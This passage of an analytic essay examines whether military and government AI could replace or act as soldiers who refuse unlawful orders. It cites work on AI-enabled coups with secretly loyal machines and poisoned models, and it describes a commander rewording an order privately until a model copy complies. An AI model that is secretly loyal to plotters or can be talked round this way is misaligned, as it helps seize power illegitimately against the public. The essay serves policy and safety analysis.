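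Choosing between whole groups may be easier than judging individuals. The Asia News Network column suggests that South Korean generals in their mid-fifties and field commanders in their mid-forties may have different assumptions about democracy. Age and rank are hard to fake, so a ruler could use them even if every officer claimed to be loyal. Units also differ, and a ruler can send one from another region without replacing anyone. Yemelyanov says the authorities did this in Novopolotsk, where outside forces made the violent arrests.

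## Deployment evidence: whom machines replace and whether machines could refuse

A ruler who wanted to stall a cascade of refusals with as few machines as possible would use them to replace the soldiers most willing to refuse. Governments mostly buy machines for other reasons, such as saving money or watching more people with fewer staff, and many of those machines work far from anywhere soldiers would be ordered to fire. Some of the machines, like some soldiers, may not obey every order.

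### Replacing nearly everyone

The best-known warnings are about much larger replacements. In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has always been a crucial check on power, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that check. They have in mind systems far more capable than those of 2025, including robots that can do everything a soldier does.

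Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) applies the argument to government offices as well as armies. As AI takes over their work, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or delay it the way commanders did in South Korea in 2024. Large bureaucracies also slow leaders down even when nobody in them objects, and automation could remove that delay too.

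Neither argument depends on who would refuse first. The 2025 report does say that a partly automated army could be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of an army's machines could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters win by convincing the whole military that they have already won.

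As in targeted replacement, a few machines decide the outcome, but they do a different job. In the coup Davidson describes, they seize the buildings while everyone else stays out of the way. That would be enough for a coup, but an order to clear the streets would fail if all the soldiers stayed in their barracks.

### The jobs machines are taking

*Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (2026), by the analyst Tim Bernard, summarises a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six AI systems that governments have used.

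| System | Where | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom (13 police forces) | Identifying suspects in the street |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combining data to flag security threats |
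| Sfera | Moscow | Recognising faces in the metro |

These systems watch people, sort them and select targets, but none replaces a person holding a rifle in front of a crowd. However, the research covered only mass surveillance, predictive policing and information manipulation, so it would not have included an armed drone or a crowd-control robot.

Armies also use AI to choose targets. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI was helping American forces quickly identify potential targets in the war on Iran. The people who once did this work at desks might have objected to a particular strike, but they did not stand beside the soldiers who would have to shoot protesters.

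Automating such posts may therefore have little effect on a cascade. Suppose a brigade of 1,000 has 200 analysts and clerks, and machines replace them all. Machines then hold 20% of the posts, far above the 4.1% that stalls the bell-curve force under targeted replacement. But if the 800 soldiers in the street watch only one another, their threshold distribution does not change.

Automating desk work can also reduce the occasions for refusal. According to Bernard, Moscow police used Sfera to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before new ones. If such arrests keep a crowd from gathering, no soldier has to decide whether to fire on it. Lavender's users stayed in their posts, but they could act on its recommendations without much review, so they had less occasion to object.

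### Cost, danger and loyalty

When governments deploy machines on the street, they will probably give them the most expensive or dangerous posts first. If soldiers' thresholds are unrelated to the cost or danger of their posts, this amounts to random replacement. In the bell-curve force, random replacement would stall a cascade only once machines made up about 37% of the force, and it would never do so if soldiers with percentage thresholds left machines out of their count.

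Soldiers' thresholds may be related to how dangerous their posts are, though. The students who switched early in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment tended to tolerate risk. If soldiers like them volunteer for dangerous work, machines that take over this work will replace more potential refusers than random replacement would. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the ruler's choice of posts and soldiers' thresholds lowers the share of soldiers that machines must replace from 37% to about 21%. But dangerous posts could also attract the regime's most committed supporters, in which case automating those posts would remove few refusers.

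Deliberate selection by loyalty matters most for targeted replacement, but there is little evidence of it. Forethought's 2025 report suggests that governments may replace employees with more loyal AI systems to increase their leaders' power, but this is a forecast illustrated with invented scenarios. None of the six systems Bernard describes took over people's jobs because those people seemed disloyal. Six systems are too few to rule the practice out, and a government that did this would have good reason to describe it as a way to save money.

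### The people machines still need

Automation also creates jobs for people who could refuse, because somebody has to operate and repair the machines, check their output and write their software. Suppose 20 operators run 1,000 armed machines, 50 each, and 4.8% of potential operators are instigators, as in the bell-curve force. A thousand soldiers would include about 48 instigators, while a random group of 20 operators has more than a one-in-three chance of including none. The ruler can also vet and pay 20 people far more carefully than 1,000. But one operator who refuses stops 50 machines, so refusal would not have to spread far to ruin the operation.

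Developers are further from the crowd but may have more influence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried in the Fortune report that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military. Some developers have already taken sides publicly. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went to court over its dispute with the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities a brief supporting it.

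Forethought's 2026 article proposes that AI researchers pledge not to work on certain uses of their technology. It argues that their employers would have to listen because these researchers are expensive and hard to replace. But the 2025 report predicts that AI will take over much of the work of AI development, which would weaken the researchers' bargaining power.

### The sceptics' case

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers must choose between two kinds of mistake. A system that flags people readily will catch many innocent ones and cause resentment, while one that flags people sparingly will miss real opponents. People also learn to avoid whatever triggers the system, and local officials manipulate the figures to please their superiors. Having humans check every alert creates a bottleneck.

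False alarms are hard to avoid because genuine opponents are rare. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, one citizen in 10,000 is a threat and the system is right 99% of the time. Out of a million people, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong, because better accuracy would change it. At 99.99% accuracy, half of those flagged would be real threats. The problem is also much smaller inside an army, where potential refusers are less rare. In a force of 1,000 whose thresholds follow a bell curve, a test that was right 90% of the time would flag about 43 of the 48 instigators and 95 other soldiers. By the same method as the earlier calculations, replacing all 138 with machines would stall refusal at just over 1% of the force. Most of the machines would replace soldiers who weren't instigators,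 but the ruler would still get the desired result. However, a 90% accurate test of soldiers' hidden intentions may not be achievable.

Iran is stronger evidence for the sceptics. The government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but these did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, which brought millions of people into the streets. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. The regime therefore still depended on people who were willing to shoot. Foreign fighters probably have fewer ties to a local crowd than local soldiers do, so bringing them in is an old way of getting a force with higher thresholds.

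China's digital surveillance also still depends on people. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point to the role of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. They also cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. They acknowledge that surveillance may be preventing other protests, so the rise does not mean that surveillance has failed.

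Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. A government that could never have built China's network of human informants can buy a ready-made surveillance system. The machines then do jobs that nobody held before, so they remove no potential refusers from the force, but the ruler avoids recruiting thousands of people who might have refused.

### Machines that refuse

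So far, the machines have always obeyed, but several proposals would have them refuse some orders. In 2021, the international law scholars Grimal and Pollard proposed in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that future military AI check orders in several stages and reject unlawful ones. The AI would also reject some lawful orders if it found that the commander was acting out of revenge or making a mistake. They compare this to the system that overrides a pilot's error to stop an aircraft from stalling, and their most extreme test case is an order to launch nuclear weapons.

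Grimal and Pollard mainly want to reduce human error in war. Forethought's 2026 article supports training government AI systems to follow the law, not just instructions. This "law-following AI" would be a more direct check on leaders. The article lists open questions, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action would break one.

Grimal and Pollard note that American soldiers may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A machine trained on the American standard might therefore carry out a doubtful order to fire that one trained on the German standard would reject. Where a ruler can change the law at will, a machine that follows the law offers protesters little protection.

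Forethought's 2025 report raises further difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal. Leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to take part in a coup. Rules that make systems refuse too often would make the systems less useful, and so make it easier for a leader to abolish the rules.

That report, published in April 2025, stated that developers' rules for AI behaviour were not designed to prevent coups. Anthropic has since addressed the issue in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The January 2026 version tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

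It is less clear what such a rule means for military versions of a model. Nossel argues in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that Anthropic implicitly acknowledges two Claudes, one bound by the constitution and another that will do almost anything the Pentagon asks, provided it can do it well.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", as Fortune (2026) reported in February, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By 5 March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a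 supply chain risk.

The dispute was about both the contract and the model. In Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, Michael objects to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model through its constitution". According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. These are real cases of a machine not doing what its government users asked, though the opinion does not suggest that any of the tasks involved a crowd.

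Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon had reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

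Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In terms of the threshold model, the Pentagon treated Claude as a potential refuser and set out to replace it. Claude was easy to identify as one because Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract and published Claude's constitution, whereas soldiers have good reason to hide a low threshold.

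Replacing Claude was harder. The military kept using it in the war on Iran after the order to stop, and Michael said that nobody could remove such a deeply embedded system overnight. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work to other models. A month later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that its agreements with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. A model that refuses can therefore delay a government for months, but the government can look for one that won't refuse.

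### One model, one threshold

Soldiers' thresholds form a distribution because soldiers differ, whereas copies of one AI model are much more alike. If one copy judges an order unlawful, the others probably will too, possibly regardless of what their neighbours do. The fleet may therefore be made up entirely of instigators or have none, depending on the order.

Suppose each of 100 soldiers independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order alone. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that 100 copies of one model carry out the order instead, and there is a 5% chance that the model judges the order unlawful. The average number of refusals is five in both cases, but with the model there is a 95% chance that no copy refuses and a 5% chance that all of them do.

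A fleet that refuses can undo the effect of targeted replacement. When machines in the lowest-threshold posts all refuse from the start, the share of the force willing to refuse becomes

max(F(x) − q, 0) + q = max(F(x), q)

which is never lower than it was before the machines arrived. With machines in 5% of the posts, the bell-curve force would have no refusals if the machines obeyed, but if they refused, every soldier would eventually join them.

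This assumes that soldiers count a machine's refusal as they would a colleague's. If they count only other people's refusals, the machines refuse alone and the soldiers obey. Soldiers might also mistake a refusal for a fault. In 1989, nobody could tell whether Xu Feng was refusing or his radio had failed. A machine that stated its reasons would be harder to misread, and if soldiers trusted its judgement of the law, it might influence them more than a colleague would.

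In practice, copies will not always act alike, because they see different parts of the street, receive differently worded orders and may respond with some randomness. Commanders could exploit this by testing an order on a copy in private and rewording it until the copy complied, whereas a soldier would notice the repeated attempts. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of working, 50 attempts would give the commander about a 92% chance of success.

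Because copies are similar, one flaw can also affect a whole fleet. Forethought warned in a 2025 report that someone who found a vulnerability common to most military systems might disable or take over many of them at once. It recommended that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, which would also make the machines' thresholds more varied. With five independent models, each with a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 23%. But if only one refused, a commander who could spare that fifth of the machines would use the rest.
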